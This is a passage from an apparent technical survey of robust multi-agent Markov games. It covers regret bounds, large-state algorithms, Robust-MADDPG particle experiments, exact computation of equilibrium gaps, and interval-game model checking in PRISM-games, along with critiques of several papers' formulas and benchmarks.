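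For Nash equilibria, they also prove that regret can be at least of order √(K∏A_i) even when the adversary can't reach unseen states. Reaching an average gap of ε therefore takes at least about ∏A_i/ε² plays. They suggest that this dependence on ∏A_i may be unavoidable in live play, since players need to know the whole kernel to find the worst case.

That explanation does not always hold for CCEs, since Wang's algorithm learns a robust CCE from a simulator without sampling most joint actions. But the algorithm needs a batch of next states for the same joint action, and live play gives only one next state per visit. In live play, Robust V-learning avoids the product only for very small radii, and whether a live learner can avoid it at ordinary radii is still an open question.

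### Large state spaces

Zheng and Lin treat games with too many states to count visits to each one. They assume that every row is a mixture of d unknown base distributions μ_j with known weights φ_j:

P⁰(s′ | s, **a**) = Σ_j φ_j(s, **a**) μ_j(s′).

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Each player puts a TV ball around every base distribution rather than around every row, which gives a *d-rectangular* set. The backup for a row is then Σ_j φ_j T_{ρ_i}(μ_j, u), which is linear in the weights.

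In place of failure states, Zheng and Lin assume that for every player, policy and step, the lowest robust value of any state is zero. A failure state is one way to satisfy this. The worst-case backup then equals 1 − ρ_i times an average over states that the nominal row can reach. (The printed formula has ρ_i where it should have 1 − ρ_i.)

The DR-CCE-LSI algorithm uses the capping formula from the second section. For each player and cap, it uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the coefficients small, to predict the capped continuation values from the weights. This gives an estimated capped average for each base distribution. The algorithm then picks the best cap for each base distribution, combines the results using the weights, and adds the reward and an exploration bonus. Finally, it finds a CCE at each state.

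A tiny change in payoffs can make a CCE's value jump, which would invalidate the statistical argument. The algorithm therefore replaces each matrix game with a nearby one from a fixed list and uses that game's CCE, so that similar estimates can lead to the same policy.

The regret is of order d · H · D · √K, where D = min{H, 1/min ρ_i}, so one player with a small radius can raise the bound for everyone. This order omits a factor of √n for n players, which comes from the bonus. Any game with finitely many states fits the model if each state and joint action has its own base distribution, but then d = S∏A_i, and the bound again grows with the product of the players' action counts.

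This bound needs further conditions, because without them the exploration bonuses can add up to order K. For example, suppose there are two base distributions and every row the learner visits mixes them equally. Half of the observed next states are worth 0, half are worth 1, and the radius is 1/2.

- If one base distribution always leads to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1, the mixture's backup is 1/4, as in Wang's two-state example.
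- If both base distributions lead to each kind of state half the time, the backup is 0.

Both cases produce exactly the same data, so the learner can never tell which backup is correct, and its bonus never shrinks to zero.

Zheng and Lin rule out such cases by requiring, roughly, that the weights vary in every direction and that the next state has a continuous distribution. The continuity condition excludes games with finitely many states. It also excludes a single failure state that the game never leaves, because all the probability is then on one point. A game would need a region of failure states to satisfy both sets of assumptions.

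In *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, Zhou and Wei (2026) allow more general ways of estimating values, but only for two-player zero-sum games with a single adversary who sides with player 2. Their learner usually plays its current pair of policies. With a small probability p, it replaces one player's policy with an estimated best response, which produces the kind of data that unilateral coverage requires. Zhou and Wei still assume that past play covers the states that the worst-case kernel reaches. Their regret bound grows like √K if coverage stays good as p shrinks, and like K^{2/3} in their linear model if the best responses are the only source of coverage.

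### Low regret and one final policy

A regret bound covers a whole run, but a user needs one policy. If a learner has a total regret of 10,000 after a million plays of a ten-step game, the average gap is 0.01 per play, but 1,000 of those plays, including the last, could each have had a gap of 10.

If all plays start in the same state, using the policy from a randomly chosen play gives an expected gap of 0.01, but the gap can still exceed 0.1 with probability up to 1/10. For this method to guarantee a gap of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the average gap must be at most εδ. Since the average gap falls like 1/√K, the required number of plays grows by a factor of 1/δ², whereas the PAC bounds in earlier sections depend on δ only logarithmically. It is better to choose the play whose upper and lower MORNAVI estimates were closest at the starting state, because their difference bounds the gap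 when both estimates are valid.

Mixing the policies works in ordinary games, where a mediator can secretly pick one of the plays and have everyone follow its policy. In a robust game, the mixture can be less stable than the policies it contains. Suppose player 1 can either take 0.1 and end the game, or take a gamble that leads to room x or room y, each with nominal probability 1/2. The radius is also 1/2. Player 2 always earns nothing and chooses which room pays player 1 a reward of 1. Room x pays in half of the learned policies and room y in the other half.

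Against any one of these policies, the adversary sends the gamble to the empty room, so taking 0.1 is optimal and the gap is zero. Against the mixture, each room gives an average reward of 1/2. The adversary does best by sending half of the probability to the end of the game, but the gamble is still worth 1/4. Player 1 therefore gains 0.15 by deviating from the mixture, even though each policy in it had no regret.

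With CCEs, regret can also be low even if some plays are unstable, because the difference is negative when players would do worse by ignoring the mediator. Zheng and Lin sum the signed differences, so a play with a difference of −0.5 can cancel one with +0.5. Counting negative differences as zero, as Wang does, would prevent this.

Zhou and Wei define regret as the value of the game minus player 1's robust value under the pair of policies used. They point out that low total regret doesn't certify an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise, so the value of the game is 0. If both players always choose heads, player 1 wins every round and the regret is −1 per round, although player 2 could gain 2 by switching to tails.

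## Testing a learned policy and computing its worst case

The sample bounds in the previous sections hold for every game an algorithm might face. Once an algorithm has learned a policy for one game, a user can also examine that policy directly. Experimenters usually run it in altered environments and record the rewards. If the game's states and actions are few enough to list, one can instead compute the equilibrium gap exactly, which is much easier than finding an equilibrium.

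### Q-learning with a nature player

Zhang and colleagues proposed two learning algorithms for robust Markov games, and in both of them nature controls the rewards. Robust Q-learning works with tables. Player i's table has an entry Q_i(s, **a**, r) for the total discounted reward the player can expect after joint action **a** in state s, when nature sets the immediate reward to r. After each move to a new state s′, the learner updates the entry:

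1. Read every player's entries for s′. Together they form a matrix game in which each player also faces its own nature.
2. Find an equilibrium of this game.
3. Move the old entry part of the way towards r plus γ times the equilibrium value at s′, where γ is the discount factor.

Every update therefore requires a Nash equilibrium of a general matrix game, which is PPAD-hard to compute. The convergence proof covers two players and needs each of these matrix games to have an equilibrium in which either both players get their highest payoff or neither player loses when the other deviates. Chicken has no such equilibrium, because no outcome gives both drivers 7 and in each of the three equilibria a driver can lose if the other deviates. For example, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves drops from 7 to 0 if the other goes straight too. Zhang and colleagues present the result as a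 proof of concept and use a different method in their experiments.

### Neural networks that learn a worst-case reward

That method, Robust-MADDPG, extends MADDPG, a deep-learning method by Ryan Lowe and colleagues. MADDPG gives each player an actor network that chooses its actions and a critic network that estimates its future reward from the state and everyone's actions. Zhang and colleagues add a nature network for each player, which outputs a reward for every state and joint action. The critic learns from nature's reward instead of the observed one, and the actor adjusts its actions to raise the critic's estimate.

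Nature tries to make its reward x as low as possible, but pays a penalty of η(x − r)² for differing from the observed reward r. The purpose of the penalty is to keep nature inside the uncertainty set. It doesn't enforce a boundary, though. Minimising the average of x + η(x − r)² gives

x = (average observed reward) − 1/(2η).

A nature network flexible enough to reach this minimum would subtract the same constant from every reward. This doesn't change which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length. But the network would also average out random noise in the observed rewards, and some or all of the method's advantage could come from this averaging rather than from worst-case planning.

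### Four games of moving particles

Zhang and colleagues ran experiments in four simulated games in which particles move around a plane. They added random noise of strength λ to the rewards during training and compared Robust-MADDPG with MADDPG. In two of the games they also tested M3DDPG, a variant of MADDPG designed to withstand changes in the other players' policies.

In *keep-away*, an agent tries to stay on a target while an adversary tries to push it off. The table shows how many steps per episode, on average, the agent spent on the target against an adversary trained with Robust-MADDPG.

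| Agent's training method | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.76 | 6.21 | 3.62 | 1.32 |
| Robust-MADDPG | 5.22 | 10.02 | 7.27 | 5.26 |

The robust agent does better at every positive noise level, but without noise it spends less than a third as long on the target as the ordinary agent. It also does about twice as well with a little noise as with none, which caution does not easily explain. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 5.26 ± 2.61 and 1.32 ± 1.36 for λ = 3.

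The other games show smaller differences or appear only in plots:

- In *cooperative navigation*, three agents have to cover three landmarks. All three methods succeed almost every time without noise, and Robust-MADDPG has a much higher success rate when the noise is strong.
- In *physical deception*, two agents try to reach a target without revealing it to an adversary. Against a robust adversary, robust agents reach it in 83% of episodes without noise and 73% at λ = 3. The figures for MADDPG agents are 87% and 61%.
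- In *predator–prey*, three predators chase one faster prey. Robust predators touch a MADDPG prey 4.64 times per episode at λ = 3 and a robust prey 3.58 times, but the reported margins overlap.

The trained policies choose actions based on their observations of the other particles and landmarks, not on rewards, so reward noise can't affect their choices during a test. The experiments therefore compare how well the methods learn from noisy rewards. They don't test what happens when the environment responds differently after training, the problem with the racing cars that motivated the work. Zhang and colleagues leave tests on real robots to future work.

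They don't report an equilibrium gap either, but pairing policies from different methods gives a partial one, since replacing one player's policy is a deviation. In the keep-away game without noise, when both players are trained by Robust-MADDPG, switching the agent to the MADDPG policy raises its time on the target from 5.22 to 16.76 steps. By this measure, the robust pair is far from an equilibrium. At λ = 3, neither player gains by switching to the policy from either of the other two methods, but this is weak evidence of an equilibrium because it tests only two alternatives for each player.

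### Deep methods for cooperative teams

Farhat and colleagues list several later methods for teams whose members share one goal. A 2023 method by Alexander Bukharin and colleagues perturbs the environment during training to encourage policies that change only a little when their inputs change. Other methods guard against errors in what the players observe.

A common way to train large teams is *value factorisation*. Each player has its own value function, and the team's value is the sum, or some other increasing function, of the players' values. Each player can then choose its best action without searching over all joint actions.

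The players' separate worst cases need not add up to the team's worst case. For example, under the row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) from the second section, two players with continuation values (10, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 10) have team values of (10, 6, 10), which average 8.8. An adversary with a total variation (TV) radius of 0.1 can lower this average to 8.4. The players' separate worst cases are 5.8 and 1, which add up to only 6.8 because their adversaries move probability in opposite directions.

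The sum of the separate worst cases is a lower bound on the team's worst-case value, but it can rank joint actions wrongly because it overstates the possible harm by different amounts for different actions. To preserve the ranking, a robust factorisation has to account for the kernel that is worst for the team as a whole.

### Two small games with uncertain transitions

Farhat and colleagues tested their online algorithm, MORNAVI, on a game with two players and two steps. At the first step each player picks a risky or a safe action. Their joint action determines the probabilities of three final states, and in each state the two players earn equal rewards.

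| Joint action | High (reward 1) | Medium (reward 0.6) | Trap (reward 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both risky | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Both safe | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.84 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

They trained MORNAVI with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) radius of 0.25, averaged ten runs, and compared it with a non-robust version of Nash value iteration, with both methods computing coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs). They then calculated each final policy's exact robust value at a range of radii. The plots show that the non-robust policy does better when the radius is close to zero and falls well behind as the radius grows.

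The table is small enough to check this by hand. At a KL radius of 0.25, two risky actions have a robust value of about 0.64, and two safe ones have a robust value of about 0.70. The two values are equal at a radius of roughly 0.08.

Farhat and colleagues report a similar advantage for TV balls, but it is harder to reproduce. If the adversary can move probability to any state, it moves ρ from the high state to the trap, whichever pair of actions the players choose. The values of the safe and risky pairs both fall by ρ, so two risky actions remain better until the radius reaches 0.75. If the adversary can use only next states with positive nominal probability, it can't send two safe players to the trap. Their value then falls by only 0.4ρ, so playing safe is better from a radius of 0.1. The reported advantage fits this weaker adversary better than the one in the paper's TV theorem.

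These plots don't show an equilibrium gap. The action pairs (risky, risky) and (safe, safe) are both equilibria at every radius, with KL or TV balls, because a player who deviates from either pair always gives the team a worse distribution of rewards. If the two learners settle on these two pairs, the experiment compares a good equilibrium with a worse one, and the equilibrium gap is zero for both.

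Zheng and Lin tested DR-CCE-LSI, their algorithm for large state spaces, on a game with two players, five states and three steps. From the start state, each player chooses 0 or 1. Let k be the number of players who choose 1. The next state is

- s₁ with probability 0.1k, where player 1 earns 1 per step and player 2 earns nothing,
- s₂ with probability 0.1k, where the payoffs are the other way round,
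- a neutral state with probability 0.9 − 0.2k, where both earn 0.45 per step,
- a fail state with probability 0.1, where both earn nothing and the game stays put.

In the training environment, the game also stays in s₁, s₂ or the neutral state for the last step. In the test environments, s₁ and s₂ lead to the fail state with probability p. The baseline is NQOVI, a non-robust algorithm for the same kind of game. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the robust algorithm earns considerably more than NQOVI when p is large. It earns less in versions of the game where p matters less. These results are also plotted, as rewards rather than gaps.

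With no reward at the first step, each player's expected total is

0.81 + k(0.02 − 0.1p).

Choosing 1 is therefore best when p is below 0.2, and choosing 0 is best above that. Each player wants to reach a different state, which is why Zheng and Lin describe their interests as conflicting, but the two states are always equally likely. The players' expected totals are therefore the same, and neither player's best action depends on what the other does, so the experiment tests caution but not how players respond to each other.

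### Why a sweep of perturbations is too optimistic

Testing a policy at several values of p gives its lowest value over the tested environments. The worst-case value is its lowest over the whole uncertainty set. Because the tested environments are only part of that set, the lowest value found in the test may be higher than the worst-case value but can't be lower, apart from random error in the simulations.

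Zheng and Lin's game shows how large the difference can be. Under their definition of the uncertainty set, an adversary with radius ρ can send the game to the fail state with probability ρ at either transition, from the neutral state as well as from s₁ and s₂. The robust value is then

(1 − ρ)(2 − ρ)(0.405 + 0.01k).

| | Value in the test with p = 0.3 | Exact worst case with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
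| Both choose 1 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Both choose 0 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

The test overstates the worst case by more than half and reverses the ranking. Choosing 0 looks safer because the test environments never disturb the neutral state. In the full uncertainty set, every state can be disturbed by the same amount, so both players should choose 1 at any radius below 1, as in the nominal game. An exact solution of the robust game would therefore earn no more than a non-robust one in these tests. The reported advantage would make sense if the learner's uncertainty set affected only s₁ and s₂, but the printed definition gives every base distribution the same radius.

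Adding test environments narrows the difference slowly. A row with three next states has six ways to move probability from one state to another, so a game with 100 such rows has 6¹⁰⁰ combinations. Backward recursion avoids this search because it finds the worst case for one row at a time.

A gap estimated from a sweep can be too large, because the sweep overstates the worst-case value of the best deviation the experimenter has found. It can also be too small, because a better deviation may exist.

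### Computing the gap exactly

When the other players' policies are fixed, player i faces a one-player problem, a robust Markov decision process. Roch and Wang (2026) spell out this reduction in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*. For each of player i's actions, they take every distribution in the original uncertainty sets and average over the other players' actions. The resulting sets are still rectangular, and their worst case is the average of the original worst cases. Unlike fictitious sets, these sets give the correct value of 1/4 in Wang's two-state example.

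Let B_{i,h}(s) be the highest robust value that player i can secure from state s at step h by deviating. In a game with a finite horizon, it satisfies

B_{i,h}(s) = max_{a_i} Σ_{**a**_{−i}} π_{−i,h}(**a**_{−i} | s) [ r_{i,h}(s, **a**) + T_{ρ_i}( P⁰_h(· | s, **a**), B_{i,h+1} ) ], with B_{i,H+1} = 0.

This is the recursion for robust values from the second section, except that player i now picks its best action instead of following π_i. The equilibrium gap is

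max over i and s of { B_{i,1}(s) − V_{i,1}(s) },

where V_{i,1} is player i's robust value under the policy being checked. Farhat and colleagues computed V exactly in their experiments, so they were one recursion away from the gap.

A second game of theirs makes a good example. It has the same final states, but the players' rewards differ, and each final state has its own small matrix game. If both players choose their best actions there, player 1 earns 1.20 in the high state, 0.45 in the medium state and 0 in the trap. Player 2 earns 1.00, 0.65 and 0. The first-step probabilities of high, medium and trap are (0.82, 0, 0.18) if both take risks, (0.60, 0.40, 0) if both play safe and (0.48, 0.22, 0.30) otherwise. With a TV radius of 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 from high to trap, which costs player 1 0.12 and player 2 0.10. The robust payoffs at the first step, player 1's first, are:

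| | Player 2 risky | Player 2 safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 risky** | 0.864, 0.720 | 0.555, 0.523 |
| **Player 1 safe** | 0.555, 0.523 | 0.780, 0.760 |

Suppose a learner outputs a policy in which each player tosses a fair coin to choose its first action and then plays optimally. Player 1's robust value is the average of the four cells, 0.6885. Always taking the risk would give (0.864 + 0.555)/2 = 0.7095, so player 1 can gain 0.021. Player 2 can gain at most 0.010, by always playing safe. The equilibrium gap is the larger of these gains, 0.021. For either matching pair of actions, the gap is zero.

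### The cost of checking

For each player and step, one can sort the states by continuation value once. With TV balls, each row then takes a number of operations proportional to S. The whole check takes about

n · H · S² · ∏A_i

operations for n players. For two players with four actions each, 100 states and ten steps, that is about 3.2 million, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. KL balls need a small one-dimensional search for each row but are also tractable.

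The work required still depends on the number of joint actions, because the other players may randomise over all of them. If everyone's policy is deterministic, the check needs only the joint actions in which at most one player deviates, such as the 91 out of ten billion in the previous section's example.

Finding a worst-case Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is PPAD-hard, because the policies must all be best responses to each other at once. To check a given profile, one solves a separate planning problem for each player, with the other players' policies held fixed. One can therefore produce a candidate with any method, even one with no guarantee, and compute its gap afterwards.

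The same recursion works for a CCE if the mediator's recommendations depend only on the current state and step, with the distribution of the other players' recommendations in place of π_{−i}. For a correlated equilibrium, player i picks the best action separately for each recommendation it might hear. Checking is harder if the mediator secretly picks one policy for the whole game, because a deviating player can learn from the others' moves which policy the mediator picked. The recursion must then track what the player could have inferred.

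Roch and Wang use a related check for games that never end, where players care about their average reward per step. They assume that every state can be reached from every other, whatever the players and adversaries do. For each player, they solve the best-response problem to get the best average reward and a relative value for each state. They then calculate how far the player's policy falls short in the best-response equation at each state. The sum of these shortfalls over all players and states is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the players' policies form a robust Nash equilibrium.

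The sum is also an upper bound on the gap. A player's loss in average reward is at most the average of its shortfalls, weighted by how often play visits each state under the worst kernel, and this average can't exceed the sum.

Roch and Wang also use the sum as a learning objective. Their algorithm reduces a smoothed version of the sum by gradient steps, and they prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. That point may not be an equilibrium, but computing the original sum at its output shows whether it is.

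### Checking with an estimated kernel

The exact check uses the nominal kernel P⁰, which a learner knows only through samples. Suppose every row of the estimate P̂ is within α of the corresponding row of P⁰ in total variation, and α is smaller than every player's radius ρ_i. Then the learner can bound the gap by running the recursions on P̂ with two radii.

1. By the triangle inequality, any row within ρ_i − α of P̂ is within ρ_i of P⁰, and any row within ρ_i of P⁰ is within ρ_i + α of P̂. The true uncertainty set therefore lies between two balls around P̂.
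2. A larger set can only lower the worst case. For every joint policy, the true robust value is at least the value computed with radius ρ_i + α and at most the value computed with radius ρ_i − α.
3. Applying the upper limit to each of player i's deviations and taking the best one gives B_i ≤ B̂_i(ρ_i − α), where the hat means that the recursion uses P̂. Applying the lower limit to π gives V_i ≥ V̂_i(ρ_i + α).
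4. Player i's gain from deviating is therefore at most B̂_i(ρ_i − α) − V̂_i(ρ_i + α).

The largest of these differences over all players and starting states bounds the equilibrium gap.

For a single backup, let the estimated row be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with values (10, 6, 0), ρ = 0.1 and α = 0.02. The radius ρ − α = 0.08 gives 6.8 − 0.8 = 6.0, and the radius ρ + α = 0.12 gives 6.8 − 1.2 = 5.6. The true backup lies between 5.6 and 6.0. If the estimated row is exact, the true backup is 5.8.

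Steps 1 and 2 hold for all policies at once, so the learner can use the same samples to choose a policy and to check it, provided that α covers every row with probability at least 1 − δ. The argument also needs balls in which the adversary can move probability to any state. If the adversary can use only next states that the central row allows, a transition missing from P̂ breaks the containment. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so KL balls need a different argument.

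The bound can be much larger than the true gap. Suppose the estimate in Farhat and colleagues' second game equals the true kernel, but the learner knows only that α is at most 0.02. For the coin-tossing policy, player 1's best response has a value of 0.7335 at the smaller radius and the policy has a value of 0.6645 at the larger one, so the bound is 0.069, while the true gap is 0.021. If both players take the risk, the bound is 0.048 and the true gap is zero.

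Reaching α = 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 8,800 samples for each of the four first-step rows, by the inequality of Weissman and colleagues. Lowering the bound for the risky pair from 0.048 to 0.01 takes about 200,000 samples per row.

In longer games the looseness accumulates. Changing the radius by 2α changes each backup by at most 2α times the spread of the continuation values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this spread is at most min{H, 1/ρ_i} at the larger radius. Adding up over H steps, and over both the best response and the policy itself, the bound for player i exceeds the true gain by at most

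4 · α · H · min{H, 1/ρ_i}.

With ten steps and a radius of 0.2, this is 200α. To guarantee that the bound is within 0.1 of the true gap, α would have to be at most 0.0005. The actual difference may be much smaller. The learner also doesn't need this formula, since the two recursions give the bound for the specific policy.

### Games too large to list

The check visits every state, so it is practical only for fairly small tables. In the keep-away game, each of the two particles has a position and a velocity in the plane, for a total of eight numbers. Dividing each number's range into 20 intervals gives 25.6 billion states, before counting landmark positions. The check also takes the radius as given. If the real kernel is further than ρ = 0.1 from the nominal one, a policy with a gap of zero at that radius may be unstable or earn less than its computed floor.

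For neural policies over continuous states, experimenters can train a new policy for one player while keeping the others fixed. In a single known environment, the extra reward this policy earns is a lower bound on the equilibrium gap, apart from sampling error. A large gain therefore shows that the original profile is unstable, but a small one may only mean that training failed to find a better deviation. In a robust game, experimenters also have to train an adversary. A weak adversary makes the deviation look more valuable than it is, so the measured gain is no longer a bound in either direction.

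Neural-network verifiers can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given region, for example that a car's steering command never exceeds some angle for a range of sensor readings. To cover several steps of play, a verifier has to combine these limits with a model of how the environment changes, and the range of possible states tends to widen at each step. If the range stays narrow enough, the combined analysis can give a lower bound on a fixed policy's reward.

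Bounding the equilibrium gap also requires an upper bound on what a player could earn with *any* other policy, including policies that no one has trained. Analysing the existing networks doesn't provide this. One way to get it is to divide the continuous states into a finite number of regions and bound the probability of moving from each region to every other. If the bounds hold for every point in a region, the result is an interval game. Smaller regions give stronger guarantees but make the game larger.

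## Model checking games with uncertain transition probabilities

A model checker is a program that takes a mathematical model and a formally stated property, and computes whether the property holds or how likely it is. PRISM-games, by Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman, David Parker and Gabriel Santos, does this for games that involve chance. An extension by He and Parker handles interval games, where the user knows only a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability.

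### What goes in and what comes out

The user describes the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and any rewards. The property is a formula in rPATL, a logic for stating what a group of players can achieve. In one benchmark, two robots cross a grid towards opposite corners, and the user might enter

⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩ P_max=? [ ¬c U^{≤k} g₁ ].

This formula represents the highest probability with which robot 1 can guarantee reaching its goal within k steps, without a crash before then, whatever robot 2 does. The double brackets name the player or coalition. Inside the square brackets, c stands for a crash, ¬ for "not", U for "until" and g₁ for robot 1's goal.

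The tool returns this probability together with a strategy for robot 1. Replacing "max=?" with a threshold such as "≥ 0.95" makes it a yes-or-no question. Replacing P with R gives an expected total reward or cost. F g₁ means that the robot reaches its goal eventually, with no deadline.

If each robot has its own aim, the user separates them with a colon:

⟨⟨r₁ : r₂⟩⟩_max=? ( P[ ¬c U^{≤k} g₁ ] + P[ ¬c U^{≤k} g₂ ] ).

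The tool then looks for an equilibrium with the highest total of the two probabilities.

### Adding nature as a player

*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) uses a small example game in which a runner wants to get home dry and an opponent has a single snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs, while the opponent throws or waits.

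- If the runner hides from a throw, the snowball is gone and the runner gets home.
- If the runner runs into a throw, the runner gets wet and loses.
- If the runner hides and the opponent waits, nothing changes.
- If the runner runs and the opponent waits, the runner gets home, stays put or slips and gets wet, each with probability 1/3.

Suppose the last three probabilities may each be off by 1/12, so each lies between 1/4 and 5/12. The method of He and Parker turns such a game into an ordinary one by adding an intermediate state after every joint action, where nature picks the distribution for the next state.

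Nature can choose from infinitely many distributions, but the expected outcome is linear in the probabilities, so at least one corner of the allowed set is always a worst case. For the running row, the set has six corners, one for each way of moving a probability of 1/12 from one outcome to another. Nature only needs to choose among the corners, so the expanded game is finite and existing methods for ordinary games apply to it.

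In a zero-sum game, nature and player 2 both minimise player 1's payoff, so He and Parker merge them into one player, which leaves a two-player zero-sum game. They prove that its value equals the robust value of the interval game, and that the value is the same whether nature moves before or after the players.

In a general-sum game, harming one player may help the other, so nature can't simply side with one of them. He and Parker make it a third player who minimises the two players' total payoff. Solving general three-player games takes a lot of computation, but here nature's choice depends only on the joint action and the total continuation value, so the tool can compute that choice first and then solve a two-player game at each state.

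### One update of one state

The tool never builds the intermediate states. It keeps an estimate of every state's value and updates each state as follows:

1. For each joint action, find the worst distribution within the intervals, using the greedy method from the second section.
2. Build a matrix game from the immediate rewards and these worst-case averages.
3. Solve the matrix game and store its value as the new estimate.

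In the snowball game, the estimates start at 1 for home and 0 everywhere else. If the runner runs and the opponent waits, nature lowers the chance of getting home to 1/4. The first matrix game, with the runner's chance of winning in each cell, is:

| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner runs** | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Runner hides** | 1 | 0 |

The runner's best strategy is to run with probability 0.8, which gives a 0.2 chance of winning against either action. The estimate for the hiding place therefore rises from 0 to 0.2. The next update raises it to about 0.284, and later estimates approach 0.375. With the probabilities fixed at 1/3, they approach 0.5.

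For a property with a deadline of k steps, the tool computes the answer in k rounds of updates. Without a deadline, it keeps updating until the estimates converge.

In general-sum games, step 1 uses the sum of the players' continuation values, and step 3 lists the Nash equilibria of a game with two payoffs in each cell. Listing them can take time exponential in the number of actions. The tool then discards equilibria that fail a robustness test and keeps the one with the highest total.

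### The filter for every-kernel equilibria

An equilibrium of the expanded game may not be an every-kernel equilibrium, so He and Parker test each candidate. They fix one player's policy and let the other deviate, with nature now choosing the probabilities that make the deviation most profitable. They call this one-player decision problem with interval probabilities the deviation interval Markov decision process. A candidate passes if neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. They only need to consider deviations that don't randomise, because a mixture can't gain more than the best of its parts.

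The printed version of this test contains a mistake. In each state, it rewards the deviating player with the difference between the player's immediate reward and the reward the original policy would earn *in that same state*. This ignores any benefit from moving to a better state.

The mistake affects the very example that He and Parker use to show why they need a filter, the game from the third section in which both players can play Y. Suppose the players receive their payoffs on arrival in the next state:

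- If both play Y, the next state pays player 1 a reward of 2 with probability p, and otherwise pays player 2 a reward of 1.
- If player 2 switches to X, the next state pays her 0.7.

She still gains 0.1 by switching when p = 0.4. But no reward depends on the action taken in the state that yields it, so every difference in the test is zero and the profile passes. The proof of Lemma D.2 introduces the error by replacing the deviating policy with the original one in one term. The published general-sum results are reliable only if the released code computes the gain differently.

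A safe replacement is to compute the most a player could earn by deviating under the kernel most favourable to it, then subtract the original policy's value under the least favourable kernel. If the difference is at most ε for both players and every state, the profile is an ε-equilibrium under every kernel. This test can reject some true equilibria, because the two values may come from different kernels.

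If no candidate survives at some state, the tool stops early. This doesn't prove that the game has no every-kernel equilibrium, because the result can depend on which equilibrium the tool kept at a later state. Suppose player 1 first chooses between a gamble, which pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and entering a room. In the room, both players earn something only if they choose the same action:

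- If both choose A, player 1 earns 0.5 and player 2 earns 1.
- If both choose B, each earns 0.3.

Both outcomes are equilibria in the room, and the tool keeps the first because its total is higher. With that choice, entering the room is worth 0.5 to player 1, which is better than the gamble under some kernels and worse under others, so no exact every-kernel equilibrium remains at the start. If the players chose B in the room, the gamble would be better under every kernel, and the game would have an every-kernel equilibrium.

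### What the benchmarks show

He and Parker took existing PRISM-games benchmarks and put the same margin, usually ±0.01, around every probability other than 0 and 1. They ran the benchmarks on a laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory. The table shows some of the larger runs. Aloha is a protocol for users who share a communication channel, and medium access is a similar problem with limited energy.

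| Benchmark | Type | States | Ordinary game | Interval game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 12 × 12 grid, expected cost | Zero-sum | 20,450 | 16 s | 32 s |
| Aloha, expected cost | Zero-sum | 2,237,981 | 4,670 s | 4,261 s |
| Robots, 12 × 12 grid, 12-step deadline | General-sum | 20,450 | 8.6 s | 2,896 s |
| Aloha with a deadline | General-sum | 413,035 | 4.0 s | 3,306 s |
| Medium access | General-sum | 33,886 | 1,148 s | 6,109 s |

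Zero-sum interval games took at most about twice as long as ordinary ones. The large Aloha model was faster with intervals, because it needed 327 rounds of updates instead of 343. Wider intervals make the states' values more alike, which can speed up convergence.

General-sum games are much harder to solve. Within two hours, the tool solved models with up to about 0.4 million states, but the robot example took over 300 times as long as its ordinary version. The total probability of success in that example fell from 0.49 to 0.40, which shows that errors of 0.01 per transition can add up over 12 steps.

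These two totals seem inconsistent with the zero-sum results for the same grid size and deadline, where robot 1 can guarantee a success probability of 0.52 in the ordinary game and 0.42 in the interval game. A Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game can't give a player less than it can guarantee alone, so that game's total should be at least 0.52. Either the two runs used different models or at least one of the figures is wrong.

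In the zero-sum cost results, robot 1's lowest expected cost of reaching the goal on a 4 × 4 grid falls from 4.55 to 4.39 when the tool adds intervals. An adversary working against robot 1 could only raise this cost. The drop is consistent with nature always minimising the reported value, even when the named player also wants it to be small. If so, 4.39 is a best case for robot 1. Computing the worst case requires nature to maximise the cost instead, which only means reversing the sorting order in the greedy method.

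The robot benchmark also has a general-sum version in which both robots minimise their expected costs. In this version, the tool found no every-kernel equilibrium, even with margins of only 0.01.

### Do learning papers lack guarantees?

He and Parker write that sampling-based methods for robust Markov games come "without model-checking capabilities or verification guarantees". They cite Shi and colleagues, Farhat and colleagues, and Roch and Wang.

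The second half of this claim is too strong if it means that these methods offer no guarantees. Shi and colleagues prove a PAC guarantee, and Farhat and colleagues prove regret bounds. In their later paper on learning, He and Parker acknowledge such results, describe several of the methods as sample-efficient, and distinguish regret bounds from guarantees about a single output.

The criticism is fairer if "verification" means checking a particular result. A sample bound describes how an algorithm performs in general, and most learning papers don't compute the gap of the policy they obtained. As the previous section showed, Roch and Wang's method can bound the gap of a given policy, and others could compute it exactly with one more recursion.

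The learning papers also use rewards instead of temporal formulas, but this matters less for simple properties. To express "reach the goal within k steps without crashing", one can give a reward of 1 on first arrival at the goal, end the game after a crash, and set the horizon to k. The expected reward is then the probability of success, and the finite-horizon theorems apply. They don't apply to properties without a deadline, and more complicated properties need extra states to record what has happened so far. PRISM-games does this translation automatically.

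The model checker's guarantee assumes that every true transition probability lies within its interval. If one does not, the computed value may be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

### Limits of the tool

He and Parker's method handles two players or two coalitions, and the members of a coalition act as one player, so it cannot handle a game in which ten players each have their own interests. Larger coalitions also reintroduce the problem of many joint actions, since the tool has to consider every combination of the members' actions.

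The user has to supply the intervals. The experiments use the same margin throughout each model, and it doesn't come from data. He and Parker leave other kinds of uncertainty set, robust correlated equilibria and more general temporal properties to future work.

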